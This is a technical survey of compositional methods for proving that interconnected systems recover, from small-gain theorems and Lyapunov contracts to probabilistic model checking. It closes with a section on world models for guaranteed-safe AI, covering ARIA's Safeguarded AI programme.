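The small-gain theorem says that two input-to-state stable components in a loop recover together if the product of their gains is below 1. For the two rooms, the proof has two steps:

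1. Let X and Y be the highest levels in the two rooms up to some time. Then X ≤ x(0) + aY and Y ≤ y(0) + bX. Substituting one into the other gives X ≤ (x(0) + ay(0))/(1 − ab), so the levels stay bounded.
2. After a long time, the starting levels no longer matter. If the peaks in room 1 still approach some level P, those in room 2 approach at most bP, and those in room 1 therefore approach at most abP. Since ab is below 1, P must be 0.

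The theorem can reject systems that recover, because gains measure only the size of an effect. Suppose a = 2 and b = −2, and x and y can now be positive or negative, like deviations from a set temperature. The second component then counteracts the first. The eigenvalues are −1 + 2i and −1 − 2i, so disturbances oscillate and fade as quickly as they would in a single component. The theorem still rejects this system, because the gains are 2 and 2 and their product is 4.

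For more than two components, checking pairs isn't enough. Suppose three rooms are connected, and each picks up 0.6 times the sound level of each of the other two. Any two of them recover together, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is below 1. The product around all three is also below 1, at 0.216. But if all three rooms have the same sound level x, each level changes at a rate of −x + 0.6x + 0.6x = 0.2x, so the sound grows. Three robots that each hold one tool can also fail together although every pair works.

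*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* covers such cases by collecting all the gains in one matrix. If the gains are constants and influences on the same component add up, it is enough for every eigenvalue of this matrix to have an absolute value below 1. For the three rooms, the largest absolute value is 1.2. Each supplier still has to disclose only its component's gains, but someone has to collect them all.

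### Lyapunov functions that add up

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the number keeps falling towards zero, the system approaches the target. Unlike the sum in the distance rule, this number has to fall whatever happens, so a Lyapunov function proves that recovery is inevitable.

Capucci and Myers apply their contracts to these functions. In their framework, each component certifies two inequalities. Let φ be a function of the component's state, α a function of its input and γ a function of its output, all of them zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Then:

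- φ′ + κ(φ) ≤ α(input), where κ is an increasing function that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Without input, φ therefore falls to zero.
- γ(output) ≤ φ(state), so the output is close to its target value whenever the state is.

For room 1, φ can be x². Its rate of change is 2x(−x + ay) = −2x² + 2axy. Since 2axy is at most x² + a²y², this gives φ′ + φ ≤ a²y². The assumption function α is therefore a²y², and κ(φ) is φ.

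Such a function exists exactly when the system is locally input-to-state stable (ISS), meaning that the ISS bound holds for states and inputs in a limited region around the target. This local property suits physical models that are accurate only near normal operation. If the region is unbounded and φ grows without limit as the state moves away from the target, the result holds everywhere.

The wiring between components must also satisfy a condition. When components feed each other, their inputs are no longer zero, which reduces the decay they certified. Capucci and Myers measure this loss with a function called slack, which depends on the components' guarantees. The components' assumption functions must add up to no more than the outside assumption plus the slack. If the slack leaves enough of the original decay, the sum of the components' Lyapunov functions is a Lyapunov function for the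 whole system, which is then also locally input-to-state stable.

The two-room example shows how this works and why the choice of functions matters. If a = 2 and b = 1/8, then ab = 0.25 and the rooms recover.

With x² and y² as the two functions, the assumptions add up to 4y² + x²/64. This is at most k(x² + y²) for all x and y only if k is at least 4. But the rooms' own decay covers only values of k below 1, so the certificate fails.

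If the second function is 16y² instead, the assumptions add up to x²/4 + 4y², which is a quarter of x² + 16y². The combined function V = x² + 16y² then satisfies V′ ≤ −0.75V, which proves that both rooms become quiet.

In general, weighting the functions in the ratio b to a gives V′ ≤ −(1 − ab)V, so this method certifies every case in which ab is below 1. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) gives a similar construction for networks of any size with nonlinear gains, scaling the components' functions to build one for the whole network. Choosing the scales requires knowing the gains of all components, just as choosing the technician's numbers required knowing about the pump.

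Slack is easy to find when components form a chain, as in the example Capucci and Myers work out. If room 1 affects room 2 with b = 10 but room 2 does not affect room 1, the functions 200x² and y² give k = 0.5. Increasing the weight on the first room makes k as small as necessary.

Their paper covers the algebra of combining certificates and leaves practical implementations for checking actual models to future work. They also want to go beyond safety and stability to the ω-regular properties, a broad class of properties of single runs. This class includes returning to the goal infinitely often, but not recoverability.

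### Contracts without a next step

The contract rule for Moore machines allows circular assumptions because an input affects the output only from the next step on. Continuous time has no next step, and *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) shows that circular contracts can then fail even for safety properties.

In their counterexample, a component starts at x = 0 and follows x′ = √w, where w is its input. It satisfies its contract, which requires that if the input has been 0 up to some time, the state has been 0 too. Connecting its output to its own input gives x′ = √x. One solution is that x stays at 0 forever, but another is x = t²/4, since its rate of change, t/2, is the square root of t²/4. In that solution x leaves 0 immediately, although every contract holds and the wiring looks correct.

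Saoud and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of satisfying a contract. With weak satisfaction, the guarantee holds for as long as the assumption has held. With strong satisfaction, it holds for some time longer, however short. Weak satisfaction is enough if the wiring contains no loops. Otherwise, at least one component in each loop must satisfy its contract strongly. The theorem also has technical conditions. For example, an output guarantee that holds at all times before t must also hold at t.

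An engineer can get from weak to strong satisfaction by delaying a component's output, sampling it at intervals, or leaving a small margin between what one component guarantees and what the next one assumes. Contracts that only keep variables within fixed bounds usually need no such changes, because weak satisfaction is enough for them even in loops, provided that a small change in the state or input changes the rates by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The square root violates this condition because it is infinitely steep at 0.

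A system can stay within bounds without recovering. In one of their examples, the two rooms have a = b = 1. If both levels start between 0 and 10, contracts prove that they stay in that range. But if both start at 10, they stay at 10 forever.

A contract of this type can't usefully guarantee that the level will eventually fall below 1. The guarantee must hold from the start for as long as the assumption does, so the level would have to start below 1. Saoud and colleagues give reachability as an example of a property that a whole run can have even when its beginning does not.

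#### A derivation: recovery with a schedule

A contract can still prove recovery if it includes a schedule. Suppose a = b = 0.5 and both levels start at 5 or less. Each room assumes that the other's level is at most 6e^(−0.4t) at every time t. Solving the equation for room 1 gives

x(t) ≤ 5e^(−0.4t) + (x(0) − 5)e⁻ᵗ ≤ 5e^(−0.4t).

This is strictly less than the limit of 6e^(−0.4t) assumed in room 2's contract. Sound levels change continuously, so room 1's level stays below that limit for at least a moment after the assumption last held. Room 1 therefore satisfies its contract strongly, and so does room 2. By the theorem, both levels stay below the falling limit at all times, so both rooms become quiet.

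The schedule turns recovery into a safety property, because any violation happens at a particular time. However, the engineer has to find a schedule that all components can keep, and no falling schedule exists if ab is 1 or more.

Saoud and colleagues use a similar argument to derive a version of the small-gain theorem. Suppose a component's output never exceeds 1 plus half its largest input, and the output is fed back as the input. If the input is at most 2.2, the output is at most 2.1, which leaves a margin of 0.1. Repeating this with smaller and smaller margins shows that the output never exceeds 2 if it starts at or below 2. This version proves only that the output stays bounded.

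### Two platforms and one pump

The rooms recover by themselves if nothing interferes. Many physical systems don't, and need active control to get back to normal. Suppose two platforms balance on pivots and tip further the more they lean. One hydraulic pump powers the actuators that push them upright. If x₁ and x₂ are the tilts and u₁ and u₂ the pushes, a simple model is

x₁′ = x₁ + u₁
x₂′ = x₂ + u₂
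|u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1

where the last line is the pump's limit. The goal is for both platforms to be upright.

A platform with sole use of the pump can recover from any tilt below 1. From a tilt of 0.6, for example, a full push in the opposite direction gives x′ = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the platform speeds up as it returns to level. At a tilt of 1 or more, even a full push can't reduce the tilt.

For both platforms together, let s = |x₁| + |x₂|. Without any pushes, s grows at the rate s. The pushes can reduce this rate by at most |u₁| + |u₂|, which is at most 1, so s′ is at least s − 1. This settles both cases:

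- If s is 1 or more, it can never fall, so the platforms can't both become upright.
- If s is below 1, the controller can divide the pump's power in proportion to the tilts, with u₁ = −x₁/s and u₂ = −x₂/s. Then s′ = s − 1, which is negative. Both tilts shrink in the same proportion, and both platforms are upright after ln(1/(1 − s)) seconds.

The platforms can therefore both recover exactly when |x₁| + |x₂| is below 1. If both tilts are 0.6, either platform could recover alone, but they cannot both recover. If the controller gives platform 1 all the power, platform 1 is upright after 0.92 seconds, but by then platform 2 has tipped to 1.5, which is too far to correct even with the pump's full power. The vehicles that shared a fuel tank had the same problem.

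The system is recoverable only under a rule that keeps the sum of the tilts below 1, because a controller could otherwise let the sum reach 1. That rule is a safety property, but it involves both platforms.

#### Fixed and adjustable shares

The simplest contract gives each platform half the pump's power. Each platform can then recover from any tilt below 0.5, whatever the other does, so an engineer can check them separately. On a graph with x₁ and x₂ as the axes, the certified states form a square of area 1. All recoverable states form a diamond of area 2, so the equal split certifies only half of the recoverable states.

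Other fixed splits give a smaller certified area. If platform 1 gets a share c and platform 2 gets 1 − c, the certified states form a rectangle with area 4c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 0.5.

The loss grows quickly with the number of platforms. For n platforms, an equal split certifies a cube with volume (2/n)ⁿ, while the true region has volume 2ⁿ/n!, so the certified fraction is n!/nⁿ.

| Platforms | Fraction of recoverable states that an equal split certifies |
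|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.036% |

An adjustable split avoids this loss. Each platform's contract guarantees that with a share c of the pump, it can recover from any tilt below c. A coordinator reads both tilts and gives each platform a share equal to its own tilt plus half of what is left over. For tilts of 0.7 and 0.2, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and both platforms can recover. With an equal split, the first platform could not. Such shares exist whenever the tilts add up to less than 1, so these contracts cover the whole diamond. The coordinator has to set the shares only once, unless something disturbs the platforms again.

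The check requires only the amount of power each platform currently needs, not details of its mechanics. In this model, comparing the sum of these needs with the pump's limit gives an exact answer because waiting always makes a tilt worse. Components that can wait safely may recover even if their needs add up to more than the limit, as the robots at the bench do by taking turns with the tools.

### Contracts with parameters

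The share c is a parameter of the platform's contract. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) defines a parametric contract through a function that maps the assumption's parameter to the guarantee's parameter. Such a contract could state that if the other room's level stays below p, then room 1's level eventually stays below any number greater than ap.

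Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2017), in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, prove a small-gain theorem for such contracts that includes the classical theorem as a special case. They reason about the contracts' parameters instead of the components' full behaviour. The theorem also applies to properties other than staying near a target, including some about recurrence and eventual progress. In their example, they certify that congestion on two connected stretches of freeway is intermittent, which is closer to recovery than a limit on queue length would be.

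Saoud and colleagues point out two limitations. The theorem covers only systems that move in discrete steps, and at least one component must satisfy its contract for some parameter value whatever the others do. This second condition gives the circular argument a starting point. For example, the rooms could meet it if each amplifier had a maximum volume.

Al Khatib and Zamani use the same approach to design controllers. They construct a controller for each component separately, so that the component satisfies its own parametric contract. They then check a condition like that of the small-gain theorem on the sequence of parameters.

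A traffic control method also chooses parameters from the current state, as the platforms' coordinator does. In *Dynamic Contracts for Distributed Temporal Logic Control of Traffic Networks*, Kim, Sadraddini and colleagues divide a road network into smaller ones and compute several possible contracts between them in advance. A central supervisor then picks the best contracts for the current traffic. *CPS Synergy Collaborative Research Efficient Traffic Management*, a slide deck from a related project, lists less conservatism and shorter delays as the benefits. However, the components then depend on a supervisor that knows the state of the whole network.

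### Networks with thousands of dimensions

The right contracts are easy to guess in the examples so far, but in a large network a computer has to search for them, and each component's guarantee affects what its neighbours may assume. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) solve this problem for discrete-time linear systems in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*.

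The method searches for viable sets, which are sets of states that a controller can keep the system inside despite all disturbances up to a given size. For a limited number of steps, the method can use a different set at each step. If the last set lies within the goal region, the controller brings the system to its goal by the final step, so the method can handle recovery with a deadline.

Each component treats the influence of its neighbours as a disturbance. Its contract assumes a limit on the disturbance and guarantees limits on its own states and control inputs. The contracts are compatible if, for every component, the combined influence of its neighbours stays within the assumed limit. The controllers then don't need to communicate, because each uses only its own component's state.

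The search works as follows:

1. Describe the guaranteed sets with symmetric shapes whose width in each direction depends on an adjustable number.
2. For the current numbers, solve a small optimisation problem for each component. The result shows how far the component is from meeting its contract, and how changing each number would affect this.
3. Add up the mismatches and adjust all the numbers so that the total shrinks.
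4. Repeat until the total is zero, which means that the contracts fit together.

Ghasemi and colleagues prove that the total mismatch is a convex function of the numbers, so the search can't get stuck at a point that is only the best locally. An earlier method of theirs could fail if the first guess was poor. If the lowest total is above zero, the search has failed, but other contracts with more complicated shapes may still exist.

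They tested the method on random networks of two-dimensional components and compared it with two methods that solve one large problem for the whole network. The table gives some of the times in seconds.

| Total dimensions | Coupling parameter | One problem, central controller | One problem, local controllers | Component by component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 0.011 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 1,047 | 192 | 0.64 |
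| 100 | 0.1 | timed out | 961 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | timed out | timed out | 27 |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | timed out | timed out | 217 |

The times for the component-by-component method exclude setting up the optimisation problems. Ghasemi and colleagues also weakened the coupling as the networks grew, because the problem might otherwise have had no solution. They scattered the components over a square of the same size for every network, so components in larger networks have more neighbours, which partly makes up for the weaker coupling. A rough calculation from the density of neighbours suggests that the neighbours' total influence on a component is about the same at 100 and 1,000 dimensions but some 50 times weaker at 20,000. The results up to 1,000 dimensions are therefore better evidence that the method scales than those at 20,000, where the components are almost independent.

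The tests also don't include a shared pump, since each component has its own limit on control inputs. The method could probably handle a shared limit because the sizes of the input sets are already adjustable. Requiring these sizes to add up to no more than a fixed total would keep the problem convex. However, each component's share would be fixed in advance, so a coordinator would still have to choose new shares when the state changes.

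### Systems that also jump

A hybrid system changes continuously most of the time but sometimes jumps, as when a thermostat switches a heater on. Some of the theory for continuous systems also applies to hybrid systems. *Input-to-state stability of interconnected hybrid systems* (2010) builds a Lyapunov function for the whole system from those of its components when a small-gain condition holds and all components jump under the same condition. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) extends weak and strong satisfaction to hybrid systems. As in continuous systems, weak satisfaction is enough for chains but generally not for feedback loops.

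Neither result covers recovery that depends on choosing the right jump. Suppose the platforms have a backup pump that an operator may switch on. From a tilt of 0.6 each, they can recover if the operator switches it on in time, but not if nobody does. Stability and invariance concern all runs, so they can't describe this difference unless the engineer first decides when the operator will act.

More recent papers address how to obtain the contracts. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) lets continuous-time components negotiate the bounds they will keep. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) starts with a temporal logic requirement for each component, calculates how much disturbance from its neighbours the component can tolerate while still meeting the requirement, and derives the contracts from these tolerances. *Contract-Based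 Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) splits a requirement for the whole network into contracts for groups of components, however the engineer has grouped them.

The 2025 and 2026 papers define assumptions and guarantees as sets of runs. Their contracts can therefore require, for example, that a component return to its goal within 20 steps, but they cannot express recoverability.

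## Combining probabilities of recovery

A system may have a path back to its goal that is too unlikely to rely on. For example, an overloaded server may need a long lull to clear its queue. Engineers then want to know how likely recovery is. The probability that the whole system recovers depends on how its components influence each other and on who chooses what they do, so multiplying the components' separate probabilities can give the wrong answer.

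### Choice and chance in one model

A Markov decision process (MDP) offers one or more actions in each state, and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The rule may depend on the history and may choose at random. Each policy determines the probability of ever reaching a goal state. In the server models with escape probabilities, transitions were random but there were no actions to choose between.

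Suppose a jammed pump can be treated in two ways. Gentle cleaning clears the jam with probability 0.495, changes nothing with probability 0.5, and breaks the motor for good with probability 0.005. Force clears the jam with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks the motor for good. If someone keeps cleaning gently until the jam clears or the motor breaks, the probability x of recovery satisfies x = 0.495 + 0.5x, so x = 0.99. If they use force right away, it is 0.9. These are the highest and lowest probabilities of recovery under any policy.

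"Recovers with probability at least p" can therefore mean two things. If a controller chooses the actions, only one policy has to achieve p. If other people or components choose them, every policy has to achieve it. The pump recovers with probability at least 0.95 in the first sense but not in the second.

The requirement must also specify a starting point, such as the moment after a jam. A stuck state has probability 0 of recovery, so requiring a positive probability from every reachable state under the best policy is the same as requiring recoverability. If the model has finitely many states, recoverability also implies that some policy recovers with probability 1. This policy always takes an action that may bring the system one step closer to the goal. If chance takes the system elsewhere, it is still in a reachable state and has another path to the goal. Each attempt succeeds with at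 least some fixed positive probability, so the probability of failing forever is 0. Therefore, if recovery has no deadline and even the best policy recovers with probability below 1, the system can reach a stuck state.

### Two parts that each recover with probability 0.99

If two pumps jam and each recovers independently with probability 0.99, both recover with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Independence is a property of the whole system, and we can't infer it from the pumps' individual recovery probabilities.

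Without independence, the two figures still limit the probability that both pumps recover to between 0.98 and 0.99, provided that they hold inside the composed system. Each pump fails with probability 0.01. If the failures always occur together, for example because the same power cut causes both, then both pumps recover with probability 0.99. If the failures never occur together, at least one pump fails with probability 0.02, so both recover with probability 0.98.

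The range is narrow for two pumps but widens quickly as pumps are added. With 100 pumps, the probability that all recover is about 0.37 if they are independent, and anywhere from 0 to 0.99 if nothing is known about how their failures are related.

Even these limits fail if someone measured the 0.99 for each pump in isolation. Suppose each pump needs a new impeller, and installing one repairs the pump with probability 0.99. If the store holds only one impeller, the probability that both pumps recover is 0. The measurements were correct, but each was made with an impeller available. In the composed system, the two recovery probabilities add up to at most 0.99, so they can't both be 0.99.

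A similar problem arises if each figure is based on a different policy. One controller might achieve 0.99 for the first pump by attending to it immediately, and another might do the same for the second. But a controller that can attend to only one pump at a time may not achieve 0.99 for both.

### Contracts with probabilities

In *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues put such conditions into contracts. They model components that run in parallel and share events as probabilistic automata, a slight generalisation of MDPs. A contract requires every policy of the component that satisfies the assumption to satisfy the guarantee too. Both the assumption and the guarantee can bound the probability of a set of runs or an expected total, such as time or energy.

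In one of their examples, a sensor detects a fault and tells a device to shut down. With probability 0.8 the sensor sends a warning first, and with probability 0.2 it sends only the shutdown command. After a warning, the device always shuts down correctly. Without one, it fails with probability 0.1. An engineer can show that the device fails with probability at most 0.02 in two steps:

1. Check the sensor alone. It sends the warning before the shutdown command with probability at least 0.8.
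2. Check the device alone, under the assumption that this is true of whatever sends its commands.

The second step doesn't require a model of the sensor. The surroundings may send the warning with any probability y, and the device then works with probability 0.9 + 0.1y, which is at least 0.98 if y is at least 0.8. By the same formula, if the device only needs to work with probability 0.97, a replacement sensor may omit the warning up to 30% of the time.

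Software checks a contract by looking for a counterexample, a policy that satisfies the assumption but violates the guarantee. It does this through multi-objective model checking, which determines whether a single policy can meet several probability limits at once. For the device, a counterexample would need y ≥ 0.8 and 0.1(1 − y) > 0.02, which is impossible because the second inequality requires y < 0.8. For larger models, the software solves a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities. This takes time polynomial in the size of the component and of the automata that describe the assumption and guarantee.

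The proof rules need no further conditions to guarantee that something bad is unlikely. To guarantee that something eventually happens, such as recovery, they also need a fairness assumption, meaning that every component keeps taking steps with probability 1. The guarantee covers every policy that meets this assumption, so the contract certifies recovery in the second, stronger sense. An engineer who wants to rely on a controller's good choices must first include that controller in the model.

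Kwiatkowska and colleagues also give rules they call circular, but the reasoning starts with a guarantee that one component gives unconditionally, so the components can't satisfy the rules by waiting for each other.

#### When independent components have dependent outcomes

Another of their rules covers two components that share no events. If one component's guarantee holds with probability p and the other's with probability q, at least one of the guarantees holds with probability p + q − pq. For two independent pumps whose guarantees each hold with probability 0.99, this gives 0.9999.

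The rule as stated is too strong when the guarantees depend on assumptions about choices. Suppose pump 1 recovers by chance with probability 0.5. An operator decides whether pump 2 recovers, and pump 2's contract assumes only that the operator repairs it with probability at least 0.5. The rule gives a probability of 0.75 that at least one pump recovers. But the operator could watch pump 1 and repair pump 2 exactly when pump 1 has recovered. The assumption still holds, but the probability that at least one pump recovers is then only 0.5.

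The pumps share no events, but whoever resolves their choices can see both pumps. The rule's conclusion is safe when the rule is used without assumptions, because each guarantee then holds whatever has happened to the other component. Kwiatkowska and colleagues appear to use the rule only without assumptions for the probabilities in their case studies.

Expected totals are easier to combine. If one pump takes an expected 3 hours of labour to repair and the other takes 5, the expected total is 8 hours, whether or not the repairs are independent. The figures for each pump must still hold inside the composed system. The sum also doesn't give the time until both pumps work, because the repairs may overlap.

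#### The case studies

The first case study is a randomised protocol by which several processes agree on a value, using a shared random coin in each round. The table gives results for three processes. K is a setting of the coin, and a higher K makes agreement more likely.

| Rounds | K | States in the full model | Time for the full model | Time with contracts | Limit on the probability of no agreement |
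|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.4 million | 3,589 s | 23.5 s | 0.229 |
| 4 | 2 | 150 million | 20,372 s | 200 s | 0.0525 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.0 billion | out of memory | 243 s | 0.000623 |

In the first two rows, the limit equals the exact value to six decimal places. The limits on expected totals were less precise. For four rounds with K = 2, the contracts gave a limit of 260.3 on the expected number of steps, while the true maximum was 212.

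In the second case study, the Zeroconf protocol, a new device chooses an address on a local network and sends several messages to check that no other device is using it. With eight messages, the exact probability of choosing an address already in use was at most about 1 in a billion, while the contracts only guaranteed that it was below 1 in 100,000. That limit is correct but more than 9,000 times too high. Checking with contracts took 32 seconds, and the full check took 142 seconds.

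Both methods gave a probability of 1 that the protocol eventually finishes, which is the property most like recovery. Here the contracts were slower, taking about 16 seconds compared with at most 11 for the full model. Contracts seem to be useful when the other components are large and a short assumption captures what matters about them.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote that assumption by hand, and they leave open which systems always have a suitable one. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, generate assumptions automatically with an algorithm that learns automata, though only for guarantees that something bad is unlikely. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) addresses models whose probabilities contain unknown parameters, and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*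 (2026) addresses models whose probabilities are uncertain.

### Components joined at entrances and exits

A program doesn't need hand-written assumptions if the components run one after another. In *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) give each component entrances and exits. When the process leaves one component by an exit, it continues at the matching entrance of the next. A string diagram is a drawing of how the components connect, and it has a precise algebra.

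Suppose a robot has lost its position in a room with two doors, L and R, and is trying to get back to its charging station. If it falls into one of the holes in the floor, it is stuck. Policy 1 gets the robot out through L with probability 0.9 and through R with probability 0.05. For Policy 2, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6. The next component determines how likely the robot is to reach its station from each door.

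| Chance of reaching the station from L and R | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.95 | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.5875 | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.95 = **0.75** |
| 0.95 and 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = **0.885** | 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.645 |

So nobody can choose the best policy for the room without knowing what is behind the doors. Policy 1 gets the robot out of the room with a total probability of 0.95, compared with 0.9 for the other policy, but it is the worse choice in the first case. In general, policy 1 is better when the chance from L is more than 11/12 of the chance from R.

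Publishing the highest probability for each door doesn't work either, because no policy achieves both maxima, 0.9 and 0.6. Using them in the first case would give 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 1.11, which isn't a probability.

The room's description therefore has to include its trade-off curve, also called a Pareto curve. Each point on the curve is a pair of probabilities, one for each door, that some policy achieves and where no policy can raise one probability without lowering the other. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the two policies, it gets the pair halfway between them, (0.6, 0.325). With only these two policies, the curve is the straight line from (0.9, 0.05) to (0.3, 0.6).

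The corners of the curve are enough to find the highest probability of recovery, because a mixture of two policies is never better than both of them. The room's supplier could leave out a third policy with the pair (0.5, 0.3), which would lie below the line, because one of the first two policies is at least as good whatever is behind the doors.

#### Combining the curves

The program combines components as follows:

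1. For each component, choose how much each exit is worth and find the best policy for those values. This gives one achievable point, and a line that no policy can cross. Repeat with other values until the achievable points and the lines are close together.
2. Replace the component with a small one that has a single action for each corner. Each action leads straight to the exits with that corner's probabilities, and otherwise to a stuck state.
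3. Connect the small components, compute the curve of the result, and continue until one curve describes the whole system.

In steps 2 and 3, the program computes a lower limit from the achievable points and an upper limit from the lines, so the true probability is certain to lie between the two limits.

Doors can work in both directions, so the robot may return to a room it has left. The chance of reaching a given final exit is the chance of getting there directly plus, for every other exit, the chance of leaving by that exit times the chance of reaching the final exit from there. The chances for one room can depend on those for another and vice versa, so the equations have to be solved together.

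Such loops can magnify small errors. Suppose a room leads onward with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009 and sends the robot back to try again with probability 0.99. The uncertainty is only 0.008 per visit, but the robot's probability of eventually getting through ranges from 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1 to 0.009/(1 − 0.99) = 0.9. In other systems, a large error does no harm because the best policy never uses the component.

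#### Speed and the number of exits

The largest gains came from systems that reuse the same few components. In one test, Watanabe and colleagues connected 2,000 rooms in a chain with a way back to the start, using only six different components. The full model had 21 million states and took 258 seconds to check. The component method took 11 seconds with coarse curves and 22 with finer ones. With 4,000 rooms, the full model no longer fitted in 16 gigabytes of memory, while the component method still took 22 seconds. For a chain of ten rooms, though, checking the full model was faster, at 1 second.

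These chains are weak evidence about accuracy. The upper and lower limits for 2,000 rooms differed by less than 10⁻⁶⁰, and ordinary computer arithmetic can represent a difference that small only if the probabilities are almost zero. An engineer would care more about precision near 0.99. In another test, on a grid of dice games, coarse curves gave an error of 1, so the result was useless. Finer curves reduced the error to 0.0007 but increased the running time from 46 to 88 seconds.

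The method had difficulty with components that have more than three exits, because each exit adds a dimension to the curve. On a grid of rooms with doors in both directions, it ran out of time after 15 minutes, while checking the full model of 850,000 states took 19 seconds.

An earlier version computes expected totals, such as the expected time to recover. Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, used it to check models with roughly 100 million to a billion states in 6 to 130 seconds. On a model of sending batches of data packets, it took 1 to 3 seconds, compared with 56 to 65 for the established program PRISM. But when they split the packet model all the way down to single states, it did not finish in 20 minutes. Splitting a system into more parts helps only if describing each part is simpler than checking it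 whole.

#### One component at a time

In a string diagram, only one component is active at any moment. While the robot is in one room, the other rooms don't change. Watanabe and colleagues don't cover components that run in parallel, such as two pumps that break down together or a server and its clients. They expect that analyzing parallel components would require much more information about each one than the probability of reaching each exit.

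Shared resources cause difficulties even when components recover one after the other. Suppose a technician repairs two pumps in sequence, with one spare impeller in the store. Cleaning a pump works with probability 0.7 and otherwise ruins it. Fitting the impeller works with probability 0.99. Each pump alone can therefore recover with probability 0.99, but both recover with probability at most 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693, because the technician has to clean one of them.

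To get this right, the model of the first repair needs two exits for success, one with the impeller still in the store and one with it used, and the model of the second repair needs two matching entrances. Each further kind of spare part that may or may not be left doubles the number of successful exits. Two kinds therefore require four exits, which is more than the method handles well.

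## What the modules of an AI world model would have to expose

The example of the technician with one spare impeller shows that a component's description has to include anything that other components need in order to recover. In a factory or a web service, one team of engineers can decide what to include. A formal world model for an AI system would probably combine modules by many authors, some of them AI systems. They would have to agree in advance on what every module's description includes. Several groups have published plans or prototypes for such models since 2024.

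### What a world model has to answer

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to answer queries about what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The model has to describe the world in enough detail to express the safety specification. It should also cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate these effects. An overapproximation includes every effect that can occur and may include some that can't.

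"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of building world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can look inside. At level 3, it consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited. At level 4, a formal proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, which means roughly that it allows everything the real system can do. One system can mix levels, for instance by using a strict model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

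People are too complicated to model both accurately and transparently, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to check that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a modular model in which scientists describe a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as elementary particles. These modules describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Recovery is harder to analyse when modules describe different things that depend on each other, such as a power grid and a telephone network. For proofs about such parts, they point to techniques that automatically infer a division into components and contracts between them.

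### ARIA's toolkit

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools for this kind of modelling through a programme with a budget of £59 million, according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, in *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), was to use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI system that would understand the real-world consequences of actions. ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers with verified guarantees.

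ARIA has since dropped this plan. In the 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated research team, so ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine learning part and expanded the toolkit. Ammann adds in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and hopes to move on to areas such as energy, transport and telecommunications.

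The thesis calls for a common basis for engineers to combine models written in different languages, such as differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets. All of these can be drawn as diagrams of connected parts, and the programme uses category theory, the mathematics of such connections, to give the diagrams a precise meaning. The planned results include ways of composing models and a library of theorems about which properties still hold after composition.

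Certificates would be stored next to the models they certify. AI systems would find the certificates, which is the hard part, and a small trusted program would check them. Ammann's standard example of a certificate is the Lyapunov function, and her reading list includes Capucci and Myers' paper on combining such functions. Capucci and Myers both lead projects in the programme.

The thesis does not list recoverability among its specifications. The closest it comes is a design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, which engineers would certify as a whole for safety, robustness and performance.

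According to ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), the most critical feature to model was the probability of reaching one state from another when that probability is known only imprecisely. This corresponds to the EF part of AG EF, the recoverability property. Participants also discussed specifications "beyond reachability" and hoped for a language that would include the modal mu-calculus, a logic that can express AG EF. Even with such a language, proving AG EF module by module would require a separate proof rule.

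### Models written by language models

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that AI agents build and check their own models while they work. In his example, an agent delivers packages in a warehouse and finds a corridor blocked:

1. A language model revises the task specification.
2. It writes a program that describes how the warehouse now behaves, in the language of the probabilistic checker PRISM.
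3. A checker such as Storm tests the program against the specification and may return a counterexample.
4. The language model corrects the program, which the agent then uses for planning.
5. The agent acts, collects new observations, and repeats the process.

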